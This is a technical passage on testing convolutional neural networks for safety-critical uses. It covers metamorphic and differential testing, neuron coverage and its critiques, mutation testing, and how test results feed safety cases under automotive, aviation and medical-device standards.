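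*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) tested three networks that had performed well in a self-driving competition run by the education company Udacity. Two were CNNs, and the third also used information from earlier frames. *DeepTest* altered photographs by changing their brightness or contrast, by shifting, scaling, shearing, rotating or blurring them, or by adding fog or rain, and found thousands of erroneous behaviours. That number is a poor guide to how often the networks would fail on a road, because testers can make as many variants of each photograph as they like.

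Choosing a valid relation takes some care. Making an image slightly darker should not affect steering. Shifting it sideways shows the road roughly as it would look from another place in the lane, where a good driver might well steer differently. Mirroring the image should reverse the steering angle, but it also puts the car on the wrong side of the road. Such relations produce false alarms if the tolerance is tight and miss real faults if it is loose.

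### Searching for disagreement between networks

Differential testing compares several networks built for the same task and treats a disagreement as a sign of error. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, turned this into a search. Their program starts with an unlabelled image that all the networks assign to the same class c. It picks one network, j, and changes the image step by step to increase

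(other networks' total probability for c) − λ₁ · (network j's probability for c) + λ₂ · (output of a neuron that no test has activated yet)

The first two terms guide the search toward an image on which network j's output differs from the others'. The third is meant to make the tests more varied, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance among the terms. Like projected gradient descent, the search follows gradients, but it needs no label and restricts the kind of change rather than its size. It can brighten or darken the whole image, cover one small rectangle, or add many tiny black rectangles that imitate dirt on the lens. In one case, a driving network correctly steered left on the original image but steered right, into a guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

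Starting from 2,000 images, the search made each of three ImageNet classifiers disagree with the others in 1,969 to 1,996 cases. For three driving networks, the range was 1,720 to 1,930. These rates are high, but the published algorithm keeps changing the brightness until the networks disagree, and its only stated limit is that pixel values must stay valid. Some of the images may have become so dark or bright that a person could not make them out either.

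The method needs networks that differ enough to disagree. Pei and colleagues compared a small digit classifier, trained on 60,000 images, with versions trained on a different number of images. When the training sets differed by a single image, the search found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. When they differed by 10,000 images, the search found one after 257 steps on average. Disagreements can also reveal bad training data. The researchers mislabelled 30% of the nines in a training set as ones, and compared a network trained on this set with one trained on the correct labels. They then looked for the training images most similar to those on which the two networks disagreed, which identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images.

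Pei and colleagues labeled new training images by a majority vote of the networks. Retraining on 100 such images raised the accuracy of their digit classifiers by 1 to 3 percentage points more than retraining on random or adversarial images. This labeling is risky because networks can share an error, and whenever the majority is wrong, retraining trains the remaining network to make the same error.

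### Searching a space of scenes

A colour image of 1242×375 pixels has about 1.4 million values, and most combinations of them look like static. In *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2017) instead searched a space with only three dimensions: the car's sideways position, its distance, and the image's contrast, each on a scale from 0 to 1. For each point in this space, a program pastes a car onto a road background and shrinks it towards the vanishing point as the distance grows. Because the program sets the car's position and size, every image comes with the correct bounding box.

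A regular grid of 1,000 points in three dimensions has only ten different values in each dimension. The researchers used a Halton sequence, which spreads points evenly without repeating values, so 1,000 points include 1,000 different distances. In two dimensions, it repeatedly divides one range into halves and the other into thirds, which makes the first four points (1/2, 1/3), (1/4, 2/3), (3/4, 1/9) and (1/8, 4/9).

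When each image takes a long time to produce, the search can use earlier results to choose the next point. Dreossi and colleagues fit a statistical model that predicts the detector's score at untested points, along with the uncertainty of each prediction, and then test the point with the lowest value of

predicted score − √β · uncertainty

where β controls how much the search favours unexplored regions. With √β = 2, a point with a predicted score of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.05 gets 0.5. A point with a prediction of 0.7 and an uncertainty of 0.3 gets 0.1, so the search tries that one first, even though its predicted score is higher.

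The published experiment used 1,000 Halton points, one countryside background and one car model, a Honda Civic. SqueezeDet, a detector designed for driving, was generally confident but had a blind spot for cars in the middle of the road on the right. YOLO did worse as the car moved away and missed cars on the far left. Because the experiment used only one background, these blind spots could come from the car's position in the frame or from what was behind it. Repeating the test on other backgrounds would separate the two causes. The researchers say a full comparison would need several cars and backgrounds.

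The number of combinations grows rapidly as scenes become more detailed. Ten values for each of three dimensions make 1,000 combinations, while six dimensions make a million. The approach also cannot find a fault caused by something outside the chosen dimensions, such as the colour of the car.

### Images generated from written requirements

Image generators can vary a scene in ways that nobody has programmed. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) uses them to test requirements, such as that a car shall not accelerate if "a vehicle is within 10 meters, in front, and in the same lane". This requirement is deliberately weaker than the Virginia driving law it is based on. Ten metres is closer than the law allows, and the requirement forbids only acceleration, so any car that violates it also breaks the law.

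The method works in three steps:

1. A program describes each training image in fixed terms, such as "within 10 metres" and "in the same lane".
2. The researchers select the images that satisfy the "if" part of the requirement and use them to adapt a general image generator, Flux. Without this step, Flux produced oncoming cars and changed the height of the camera.
3. The adapted generator makes new images, and the network fails a test if its output breaks the "then" part, here by giving an acceleration above zero.

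In one study, researchers tested networks against 19 requirements for handwritten digits, faces and driving, using 1,000 images per requirement in each of ten runs. The networks violated 17 of the requirements at least once. The digit and face classifiers were vision transformers, so only the driving network, a ResNet-34, was a CNN. It violated five of its seven requirements, two of them in only about 0.3% of tests.

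Some of these failures came from invalid test images. One requirement was for the car to accelerate if the light is green and no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead. The researchers inspected 30 of the failures, and every image showed a vehicle within 10 metres, so the network was right not to accelerate. The generator had apparently not learned the distance. When the researchers removed images from its training set that showed vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead, only one test in 1,000 failed, and that image was also invalid.

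Mozumder and colleagues report false positive rates below 11.5%, but the formula they use is

false positive rate = (share of tests failed) × (share of failures with an invalid image)

For the green-light requirement this gives 11.3% × 100% = 11.3%. Every failure in the sample was a false alarm, even though the figure looks tolerable. A developer investigating failures needs to know what share of them are valid. The researchers inspected images only for requirements with a pass rate below 90%, so the few failures behind some of the 17 broken requirements might also be invalid.

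Another requirement, that the car should slow down if a red or yellow light controls its lane, was badly written. The network broke it very often, but in the failing images the light was red and a long way off. The sensible fix may be to add a distance to the requirement, so these failures are useful to know about but don't show a fault in the network.

The researchers also generated animal pictures for three ImageNet classifiers, including EfficientNet, a CNN. Of the 932 failures they examined, 36.3% were common to all three classifiers. The most frequent wrong labels in this group were two kinds of flower, given to pictures such as one of a moth on a daisy. Whether "daisy" is an error for such a picture depends on what the product is for. Differential testing would miss any image to which all three classifiers gave the same wrong label.

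### Editing one feature at a time

*SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) combines generated images with a metamorphic relation. It starts with 100 images on which the network meets a requirement, and uses an image-editing model to change one feature that should not matter, such as the colour of the car ahead. Ten edits per image give 1,000 tests per feature. A vision-language model then compares each failing image with its original and describes the differences, and the program groups similar descriptions. The next round tests the most common differences separately. In one case, this revealed that teal cars caused failures, although nobody had listed teal as a colour to try.

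The table shows some of the results. The first six rows are for the same driving network as before, and the last is for a CNN that finds rocks in pictures from Mars rovers.

| Requirement | Change | Tests failed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Do not accelerate towards a close vehicle | Vehicle becomes green | 39.7 |
| | Vehicle becomes a truck | 10.5 |
| | Vehicle becomes a green truck | 25.5 |
| Do not steer left from the leftmost lane | Different lighting | 29.1 |
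| | Different traffic-light pole | 26.7 |
| | Both | 51.3 |
| Detect big rocks | Dust storm | 2.4 |

A network that accelerates towards green cars has a serious fault, but few cars are green, so an average over ordinary test images would probably miss it. Failures grouped by feature are also much easier to act on than a folder of thousands of images. The researchers conclude that combined changes make the network more vulnerable, but this is not always true, since green trucks caused fewer failures than the colour green alone.

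The results for backgrounds are harder to interpret. When the editor changed the whole background, the network met the leftmost-lane requirement in only 9.7% of tests, far fewer than when the editor changed single features. The network had learned to drive from simulator images, so it may have failed because the edited scenes no longer looked like those images. The driving images were also artificial before editing, because the *RBT4DNN* generators had produced them. A control would help, as it did with the swapped X-ray markers. The tester could use the editor to make a trivial change, such as slightly altering a cloud, and count how many tests still fail.

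Classifiers judged that 93.4% of the edited images still satisfied the "if" part of their requirement. For one requirement paired with the tree-density feature, the figure was 71.4%. The researchers concluded from examples that the classifiers were underestimating. Even if that is right, an average over all images can be misleading, because invalid images are more likely than valid ones to be among the failures, as the green-light case shows. Inspecting a random sample of the failing images is therefore better. If 30 out of 30 are valid, at least about 90% of all the failures are valid, with 95% confidence.

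A failure rate on generated images also does not estimate the failure rate in use. In the SEFAR experiments, an average of 16.3% of tests revealed a failure, but the researchers had chosen which features to change and focused on those that caused problems. The failure rate on a road depends on how often such scenes occur there.

### Neuron coverage

Since almost any image runs every line of a CNN's code, code coverage cannot show what the tests have missed. Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage instead. For a set of test images T, a set of neurons N and a threshold t, it is

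NC(T) = (number of neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one image in T) / (number of neurons in N)

Ten random inputs ran all of the code but covered at most 33.1% of the neurons in the digit classifiers and 1.5% in the ImageNet classifiers. These figures are for t = 0.75, with each layer's outputs rescaled to the range 0 to 1.

There is some evidence that coverage reflects the variety of a test set. In a digit classifier with 268 neurons, a typical image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, compared with 46 for two images of different digits. A test set that contained only sevens would therefore tend to have lower coverage than one with all ten digits.

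The analogy with code is weak, though. An untested line of code could contain any error, so running it even once provides some information. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* that nearly every image exercises nearly every neuron, and that the network's behaviour depends on the neurons' values. If a neuron exceeds the threshold for one clear photograph of a cyclist, that is no evidence that it will respond correctly to a cyclist at dusk.

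### One neuron or thousands?

A filter in a convolutional layer produces a feature map, and researchers disagree about whether to count the map as one neuron or each position in it as a separate neuron. The choice can change the score completely. The bright stripe from the first section gave the feature map (0, 3, 0, 0), which becomes (0, 1, 0, 0) after rescaling, with an average of 0.25. Shifting the stripe by one pixel gives (0, 0, 1, 0), which has the same average.

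| Test images | Every position, t = 0.2 | One average, t = 0.2 | Every position, t = 0.5 | One average, t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original stripe | 25% | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Original and shifted stripe | 50% | 100% | 50% | 0% |

If coverage counts every position in a feature map, a tester can raise it just by moving the same object around the frame. Using only the map's average removes the effect of position, but small objects then have little effect on the average. A distant pedestrian who produces a response of 1 at one position in a 14×14 map raises the average by only 0.005.

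Tian and colleagues say that they average each feature map, and they use a threshold of 0.2. Other papers are less clear, but we can probably infer their method from their numbers. Pei and colleagues count 1,560 neurons in DAVE-2, a steering network designed by NVIDIA, which fits one value per feature map. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) counts 82,669 in the same network, which fits counting every position. At a threshold of 0.75, ten images covered 2.5% of DAVE-2 with the smaller count, while 100 images covered only 0.72% with the larger one. Usman and colleagues' scores for LeNet-1, a small digit classifier, are all multiples of 1/42, which suggests they counted 42 units, far too few to include every position.

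A coverage figure for a CNN therefore means little unless the tester also reports how they counted the convolutional layers, what threshold they used and how they rescaled the values.

### The main variants

Later criteria divide each neuron's output range more finely. Suppose a neuron's outputs on the training images ran from 0 to 10. k-multisection coverage with k = 5 divides this range into five equal sections and counts how many the tests reach, so outputs of 1, 3 and 3.5 cover two sections, or 40%. Boundary coverage counts outputs below 0 or above 10, and strong activation coverage counts only those above 10. Top-k coverage counts a neuron if it is among the k most active in its layer for some test image.

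Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) comes from safety-critical software, where tests must show that each condition in a decision affects the outcome on its own. In the version for networks, testers look for pairs of images between which one neuron changes while the others in its layer do not, and a neuron in the next layer changes too. Each change can be in a neuron's sign or its value.

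Usman and colleagues measured these criteria on the standard test sets for LeNet-5, which reads digits, and ResNet-20, which classifies CIFAR-10 images.

| Criterion | LeNet-5 (%) | ResNet-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, t = 0 | 96.1 | 100 |
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.5 | 74.0 | 99.2 |
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.75 | 67.1 | 14.0 |
| k-multisection, k = 10 | 90.7 | 98.8 |
| k-multisection, k = 1,000 | 59.1 | 71.2 |
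| Boundary | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| Strong activation | 1.2 | 6.5 |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 82.4 | 65.1 |
| MC/DC, sign changes in both layers | 10.6 | 24.7 |
| MC/DC, value changes in both layers | 15.2 | 99.6 |

ResNet-20's test set looks almost complete at a threshold of 0.5 but very poor at 0.75, and the definition doesn't specify which threshold is right. The software can also miscalculate coverage. For top-k coverage with k = 1,000, the reported scores are 4.9% and 3.9%. Under the stated definition, raising k can't reduce the number of neurons covered, so the tool must have calculated something else.

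### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this on eight networks, six of them convolutional. They added a second goal, activating more neurons, to two adversarial attacks and varied its weight. This produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each. Using four thresholds, they calculated the correlation between neuron coverage and three properties of the suites for every combination of network, attack and threshold. Correlations above 0.7 count as strong.

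| Property | Strong positive link | Negative link | Results in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects defects (the attack succeeds) | 2 | 33 | 64 |
| Images look natural | 1 | 44 | 64 |
| Predicted labels spread evenly over classes | 3 | 21 | 64 |

Both strong correlations with defect detection came from a network without convolutional layers. ResNet-56 was the best CNN in this respect, with moderate correlations of 0.52 to 0.59 in five of its eight results. For DenseNet-121 under one attack, the correlation was −0.83 at a threshold of 0 but 0.13 at a threshold of 0.75.

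Part of the negative result follows from the experiment's design, because optimising an attack for a second goal usually makes it worse at the first. The average success rate fell from 65% with no weight on coverage to 35% with the highest weight. The experiment also counts only successful adversarial attacks as defects. It is good evidence against generating images to maximise coverage, as *DeepXplore* and *DeepTest* do. It is weaker evidence about whether a set of real photographs with higher coverage would reveal more faults than a set with lower coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues say they do not consider the measure useless.

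Tools that raise coverage do find many failures. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) suggest this is because adversarial examples exist almost everywhere in the space that these criteria divide up, while natural images are sparse. A tool that searches for errors will therefore find them wherever it looks, and people may wrongly credit the coverage goal.

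Pei and colleagues' own experiments support this. In three runs on digits without the coverage term, their search found 871, 789 and 734 disagreements, and in three runs with it, 776, 680 and 658. The term raised coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points. They argue that the disagreements found with the term were more diverse, which would matter because a thousand failures with the same cause are little more useful than one. But they measured diversity by how much the pixels differed from the original image, and a larger change to the pixels doesn't necessarily reveal a different fault.

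### Coverage without a threshold

In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage (NLC), which avoids the arbitrary threshold by measuring how widely the outputs of a layer spread. For a layer with m neurons, it is

NLC = (1/m²) · Σ_i Σ_j |covariance of neurons i and j|

and the score for the network is the sum over its layers. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, so for a single neuron NLC is just the variance of its outputs. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, it did better than earlier criteria.

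Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC is not a coverage measure, because extra tests can lower it. Suppose two images give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10. The mean is 0 and the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. Adding two images with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5, although the test set still includes the first two images.

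Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this by ignoring any images that would lower the score, so the result depends on the order of the tests. If the images with ±5 come first, the score is 25 and then rises to 62.5. If those with ±10 come first, the score is 100 and the program ignores the others. Kim and colleagues shuffled the standard test sets 20 times for each of three CNNs. The highest and lowest scores differed by up to 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and 10.4% on ImageNet.

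They found two further problems with NLC. It has no maximum, so a tester cannot use it to judge how much testing remains. The last layer also contributed over 89% of the total in every case, so the score mostly measures the spread of the network's final outputs and reflects its filters very little. Reporting each layer separately would solve the second problem but not the first.

Kim and colleagues also dispute the method Yuan and colleagues used to show that NLC works. The original experiments assumed that some test sets were better than others and checked whether NLC ranked them the same way. One assumption was that ordinary test images are better than images with small adversarial changes that leave the label unchanged. Kim and colleagues compared the two on 101 deliberately faulty networks. The ordinary images exposed 44 of them and the altered images 46. Though tiny, this difference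 shows that the assumed ranking does not always hold.

### What coverage is still good for

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers and still lists the relationship between coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem. High coverage is therefore not evidence of safety, and reaching a coverage target is a poor reason to stop testing.

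Low coverage can still be informative. If 500 new night-time images activate no neurons that the daytime images had not already activated, they may be less varied than the tester hoped. Usman and colleagues suggest that neurons no image activates could be removed, which could help to fit the network on a small chip. The low boundary scores in the table above show that standard test images rarely push a network outside the range it reached in training, so testers learn little from them about how it handles unusual input. These uses all compare test sets on the same network with the same settings, which avoids most of the problems with counting and thresholds.

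### Surprise and input-space coverage

Surprise adequacy measures how unusual a test image is to the network, by comparing its internal outputs with those for the training images. One version uses the Mahalanobis distance, which for a single neuron is

surprise = |output − training mean| / training standard deviation

With a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, an output of 11 has a surprise of 3. To get a coverage score, the tester divides a range of surprise values into equal intervals and counts how many contain at least one test image. With five intervals from 0–1 to 4–5, images with surprises of 0.3, 0.8, 1.4 and 3.2 cover three. The score encourages a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images, and adding a test never lowers it. But the tester still has to choose the upper limit of the range. Someone also has to check that the surprising images are valid, because a picture of static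 may be as surprising as one of a rare vehicle.

Input-space coverage measures which kinds of image the tests include, without looking at the network's neurons. One example is the condition grid derived from the operational design domain. Another is input domain coverage, which uses a second network to compress each image into a few numbers, then measures how many combinations of their values the tests include. If there are eight numbers, each divided into five ranges, they form 28 pairs with 25 combinations each, so covering every pair takes 700 combinations. Covering all eight numbers together would take 390,625. Kim and colleagues report that this measure correlates strongly with fault detection.

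These measures do not depend on how anyone counts neurons, and they stay the same when developers retrain the network. A gap in a condition grid also has a plain meaning, such as "no images of snow at dusk". The compressed numbers are rarely as easy to interpret. The network that produces these numbers also learns from existing images, so it may be unable to represent a kind of scene that those images lack.

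### Mutation testing

Mutation testing checks the tests themselves. The tester makes faulty copies of the network, called mutants, and runs the test set on each. If the results reveal that a mutant is worse than the original, the test set has "killed" it, and

mutation score = mutants killed / mutants made

The 101 faulty networks in Kim and colleagues' experiment were mutants from DeepCrime, a tool that imitates common mistakes by developers. The ordinary CIFAR-10 test set detected 44 of them, a score of 44%. Some mutants may work as well as the original network, and no test can or should detect those, so the score does not mean that 56% of serious faults would escape the test set.

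The score is only as relevant as the seeded faults, but a developer can design mutants around a particular hazard. For example, they could retrain a pedestrian detector without any night-time images. If its test results hardly change, either the test set has too few night scenes or the detector didn't need those images. Testing both versions on a few hundred new night-time photographs would show which. The main drawback is computing time, because each mutant of this kind has to be trained from scratch, and more than once if chance differences between training runs are large.

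Kim and colleagues recommend judging coverage criteria in the same way, by whether they help to find seeded or real faults, but note that there is no comprehensive collection of real neural network faults yet. A company could start its own by keeping every image that has caused a failure in development or use, and the version of the network that failed. If a new test method cannot find those faults in the old versions, it is unlikely to find new ones.

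## From test results to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its main claim might be that a car will stop at stop signs on British roads by day and night. Narrower claims support it, such as that the network detects signs in rain, and each needs evidence. Much of that evidence is tests the network passed, so the strength of the case depends on how much passing those tests can prove.

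### How much a clean record proves

If a network fails on a share p of images, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the p for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Showing with 95% confidence that a network fails on fewer than one image in a million takes about three million independent images without a failure, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the network fails once during the test, the tester needs about 4.7 million images. At one minute per label, labelling three million images takes 50,000 hours. Even at one failure per million frames, a network that processes ten frames a second would fail about once every 28 hours on average.

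Three million frames of video take only 83 hours to record, but consecutive frames are not independent. They show the same sign from nearly the same place, so a network that misses it in one frame will probably miss it in the next. If each approach to a sign produces 50 frames, three million frames come from 60,000 approaches. If the network also gets the frames in each approach either all right or all wrong, the bound is 3/60,000, or one in 20,000. Testers should therefore count approaches instead of frames. Driving past the same sign 100 times is also weaker evidence than driving past 100 different signs.

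The bound also holds only for the mixture of conditions in the sample. If 30,000 of the three million images show rain at night and the network fails on none of them, the test limits the failure rate in those conditions only to one in 10,000. For a customer who does a fifth of their driving on rainy nights, those conditions alone could add two failures per 100,000 images, 20 times the overall bound. The test gives no bound for snow if the sample contains none.

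Retraining creates a new network, and the bound established for the old one doesn't apply to it. If developers correct the failures and rerun the same images, they learn little from a clean result, because they have adjusted the network until it passed those images.

### Three automotive standards

ISO 26262 deals with faults in a car's electronics, such as a flipped bit or a programming error. Developers rate each hazard for severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and controllability (1 to 3, where 3 means people can hardly prevent the harm). The total determines the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest, and 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. Failing to brake for a pedestrian in ordinary traffic could score 3 + 4 + 3 = 10. If most drivers could take over in time, the controllability score would fall to 2 and the level to ASIL C.

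ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but does not perform well enough. For example, a network may miss a cyclist in fog without having any fault. Most CNN failures are of this kind, including those caused by one-pixel shifts, shortcuts and image corruptions. Pavlitska and colleagues point out that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks.

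*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, December 2024) fills part of this gap. It covers hardware errors, systematic errors and inadequate outputs in a car's AI components, with a focus on machine learning. It has separate chapters on assurance arguments, data, testing and operation. But its scope excludes the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks, so developers have to work out for themselves that a CNN needs a shift sweep or a padding test. ISO lists the document as due for revision.

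### Rating the risks of driving networks

Developers who must choose their own tests need to know which limitations matter most. Pavlitska and colleagues rated five limitations for cars that can drive themselves at least part of the time. They combined the hazard analysis from ISO 26262 with the threat analysis from ISO/SAE 21434, a car security standard that rates each attack by its impact and feasibility.

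| Limitation | Hazard | Example of an attack | Security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The car hits an object it missed in unfamiliar conditions | Putting an unfamiliar object in the road | High |
| Efficiency | The answer comes too late to brake or steer | Flickering lights that slow perception | Medium or low |
| Explainability | Developers cannot find a failure before it causes harm | Errors that nobody can trace | Medium |
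| Plausibility | A false obstacle triggers a wrong manoeuvre | An object with an unrealistic shape | Medium |
| Robustness | An altered input causes a crash or a missed object | A sticker on a vehicle, or manipulated training images | High |

The high ratings for generalisation and robustness are plausible, but Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that all the ratings are their own judgement. They used no incident data or expert panel. They rate the sticker attack as moderately feasible because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle. But published attacks rarely worked on the four commercial cars, so the rating may be too high for an attacker without access to the car's neural network, though it may be about right for one who has the weights. A manufacturer can use the same procedure but should replace such judgements with its own test results.

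### A stop-sign detector from requirement to evidence

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through an example for BSI, the British standards body. The example is a detector that finds traffic signs for a self-driving vehicle on UK roads. Each step turns a broad requirement into a more specific one.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
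| Vehicle | No more than a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles |
| Detector | Find a stop sign on the planned path in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report no false sign in at least 99% of frames without one, and locate signs to within 1.2 metres |
| Network | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs, across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage |
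| Data | Images like those from the vehicle's camera, only UK signs, each box around the whole sign, equal numbers of each sign, and every feasible combination of conditions |

A miss rate of 5% per frame may be acceptable because the vehicle has many chances to detect each sign. At 30 miles per hour it covers 80 metres in six seconds, or about 60 frames at ten per second. If misses were independent, the network would almost never miss a sign in most of those frames. But a network that detects 19 of 20 signs in every frame and never detects the other one also has a 5% miss rate. Hawkins notes that the system's designer can specify how many detections each sign needs. The test report should then give the share of signs that meet this number, as well as the miss rate per frame.

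The limit on false signs has the same weakness. One false detection per 100 frames means one every ten seconds on average. If the vehicle acts only after three in a row, and the errors are independent, it would make a false stop about once in 28 hours. But an advertising board that resembles a stop sign could easily fool the network in three successive frames, so the actual rate of false stops depends on how many such boards there are.

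A network can meet the network requirement and still fail a detector requirement. For example, a network that finds 90% of signs and reports no false ones has an average precision of 0.90, which meets the network requirement, but it fails the detector requirement to detect signs in 95% of frames. Hawkins says developers have to justify that the chosen threshold satisfies all three detector requirements. Reporting the detection rate and false alarm rate at the confidence threshold used in the vehicle would avoid this problem.

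The data requirements are hard to meet in full. The six conditions have three or four levels each, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. One image of each of the 43 kinds of sign in each combination would take 74,304 images, and the example uses about 52,000. Some combinations are impossible, and the team merged some rare signs into one class, but most of the remaining combinations could still have only an image or two. The team had too few images of heavy rain, so it added synthetic ones.

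The images also came from Germany. The team removed signs that do not occur on UK roads and checked that the cameras were comparable. However, Germans drive on the right, so roadside signs usually appear on the opposite side of the picture from those in the UK. A heat map of detection by position would show whether the network depended on where signs appeared.

Separate staff assembled the final test set, which included extreme conditions and difficult combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Where real photographs were unavailable, they altered existing ones. Testing on altered photographs is fair only if the training team used different programs for any images it altered.

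One claim in the safety case is that the network detects stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver. As evidence, Hawkins reports that the chosen network kept its average precision at 0.90 or above up to a simulated haze level of 0.5. To support the claim, the team would also need to know what visibility in metres this level represents, and how well drivers detect signs at that visibility. If the network falls short, the developers can retrain it or restrict the vehicle to thinner fog. If they restrict it, the vehicle must also be able to recognise when the fog is too thick.

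Hawkins leaves hardware faults to another part of the safety case. That division works only if someone repeats the fault-injection tests after every retraining, because the harm from a flipped bit depends partly on the weights.

### Redundancy and shared failures

A network need not be almost perfect if another part of the system catches its errors. ISO 26262 allows developers to split an ASIL D requirement between two components developed to ASIL B, provided that the components are sufficiently independent. For two detectors A and B,

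P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails when A fails)

If two networks, A and B, each fail on one image in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on one image in a million. If B instead fails on a tenth of the images that A fails on, both fail on one image in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

Networks built for the same task often share failures. Mozumder and colleagues tested three classifiers on generated animal pictures, and more than a third of the failures they examined were common to all three. At that rate, adding a second classifier would remove fewer than two thirds of the first one's errors. Two networks can also fail together because they learned the same shortcut from the same training photographs, receive images through the same muddy lens, or are vulnerable to the same attack.

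Redundancy does not reduce the number of images needed to prove a low joint failure rate by testing. Suppose A fails on k of n images and B is right on all k. The bound on B's failure rate in those cases is 3/k. A's own failure rate is about k/n, so the bound on the joint rate is

(k/n) × (3/k) = 3/n

If two detectors never fail together in a test, the bound on their joint failure rate is the same as for a single system with a clean record. Anyone who claims a joint rate of one in a million after testing each detector on a few thousand images is assuming that the detectors fail independently. The design has to justify that assumption, for example by pairing the camera with a radar, which does not depend on visible light and is much less affected by fog. Different hardware does not guarantee independence, though. The striped patterns that misled stereo cameras also misled a system that combined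 stereo with lidar.

If the car brakes when either of two detectors reports an obstacle, it misses fewer obstacles but brakes for the false alarms of both. If it instead follows the majority of three detectors, each wrong one time in 1,000, the majority would be wrong about three times in a million, provided the detectors' errors are independent. A majority vote reduces both missed obstacles and false alarms, but it still cannot correct errors that two of the detectors share.

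A runtime monitor reduces the rate of unnoticed errors from p to p × (1 − c), where c is the share of the network's errors that trigger an alarm. If p is one in 1,000 and c is 90%, the rate falls to one in 10,000. Testers have to measure c on the network's actual errors, not on a collection of unfamiliar images. The vehicle also needs a safe response to the alarm, because stopping in a motorway lane may be more dangerous than continuing with a doubtful detection.

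### Aviation rules in late 2026

Aviation authorities traditionally expect engineers to trace each piece of software back to a requirement, which nobody can do for a learned weight. Daedalean and EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021) describes a W-shaped development process to replace the usual V-shaped one, in which requirements lead down to code and tests lead back up. The W adds a middle stage for managing the data, training the network and verifying the result. Engineers then implement the trained network on its target hardware and verify it again. The second check matters because compressing a CNN to fit a small chip can change its outputs.

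A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aerospace standards, has worked since 2019 on a detailed version, called both ARP6983 and ED-324. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, with a new target of December 31, 2026.

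The first edition will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, which includes most CNNs. It will apply only up to development assurance level C. Levels A and B are for functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, so a CNN that alone guided an automatic landing would be outside its scope. Level C corresponds to failures classed as major, which engineers usually require to be rarer than about one in 100,000 flight hours. By the 3/n rule, proving this through flights alone would take 300,000 hours without such a failure. The draft leaves out information security, so developers must address adversarial patches separately.

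The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing guidance and binding rules in parallel. Its March 2024 concept paper covers systems that assist or cooperate with people, and a new issue proposed on June 3, 2026, adds advanced automation, in which a person may supervise remotely or not at all (EASA, 2026). EASA accepted comments on the new issue until August 12. In November 2025, the agency proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness (NPA 2025-07), which it links to the EU's AI Act and expects to maintain the current level of safety.

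None of this rulemaking was complete in late 2026. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) sets 2027 as the date for the decision on the specifications and for general guidance on how to comply. Rules for some areas of aviation, such as aerodromes, are due in 2028. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (September 2026) also describes the agency as moving towards requirements for each domain. A company that applies for approval before the rules are complete has to agree with the authority on what evidence is sufficient. EASA suggests that authorities ask whether the validation covers normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, and how the operator will detect a decline in performance after deployment.

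EASA also applies the principle of redundancy to AI tools that approved organisations use. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if people rely on the output without that check. For a CNN that looks for cracks in engine blades, an inspector who examines every blade without seeing the CNN's output would count as an independent check. Inspecting only the blades the CNN has flagged would not be enough, because nobody would notice the cracks it missed.

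### Medical devices

Radiologists provide the second check for many medical CNNs. The FDA's clearance file for the Fujifilm nodule detector therefore compares radiologists' performance with and without the software. This tests the combined system, which supports the safety claim more directly than a test of the network alone. But the radiologist's check is not independent of the software. A radiologist may look less carefully at areas the software has not marked, so a study should count the nodules that radiologists found unaided but missed with the software.

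The sample size also limits the claim. Even if a detector found a nodule in all 100 of the Fujifilm study's positive scans, its true miss rate on such scans could be as high as 3%. This upper limit would be much higher for rare kinds of nodule, because fewer scans would contain them.

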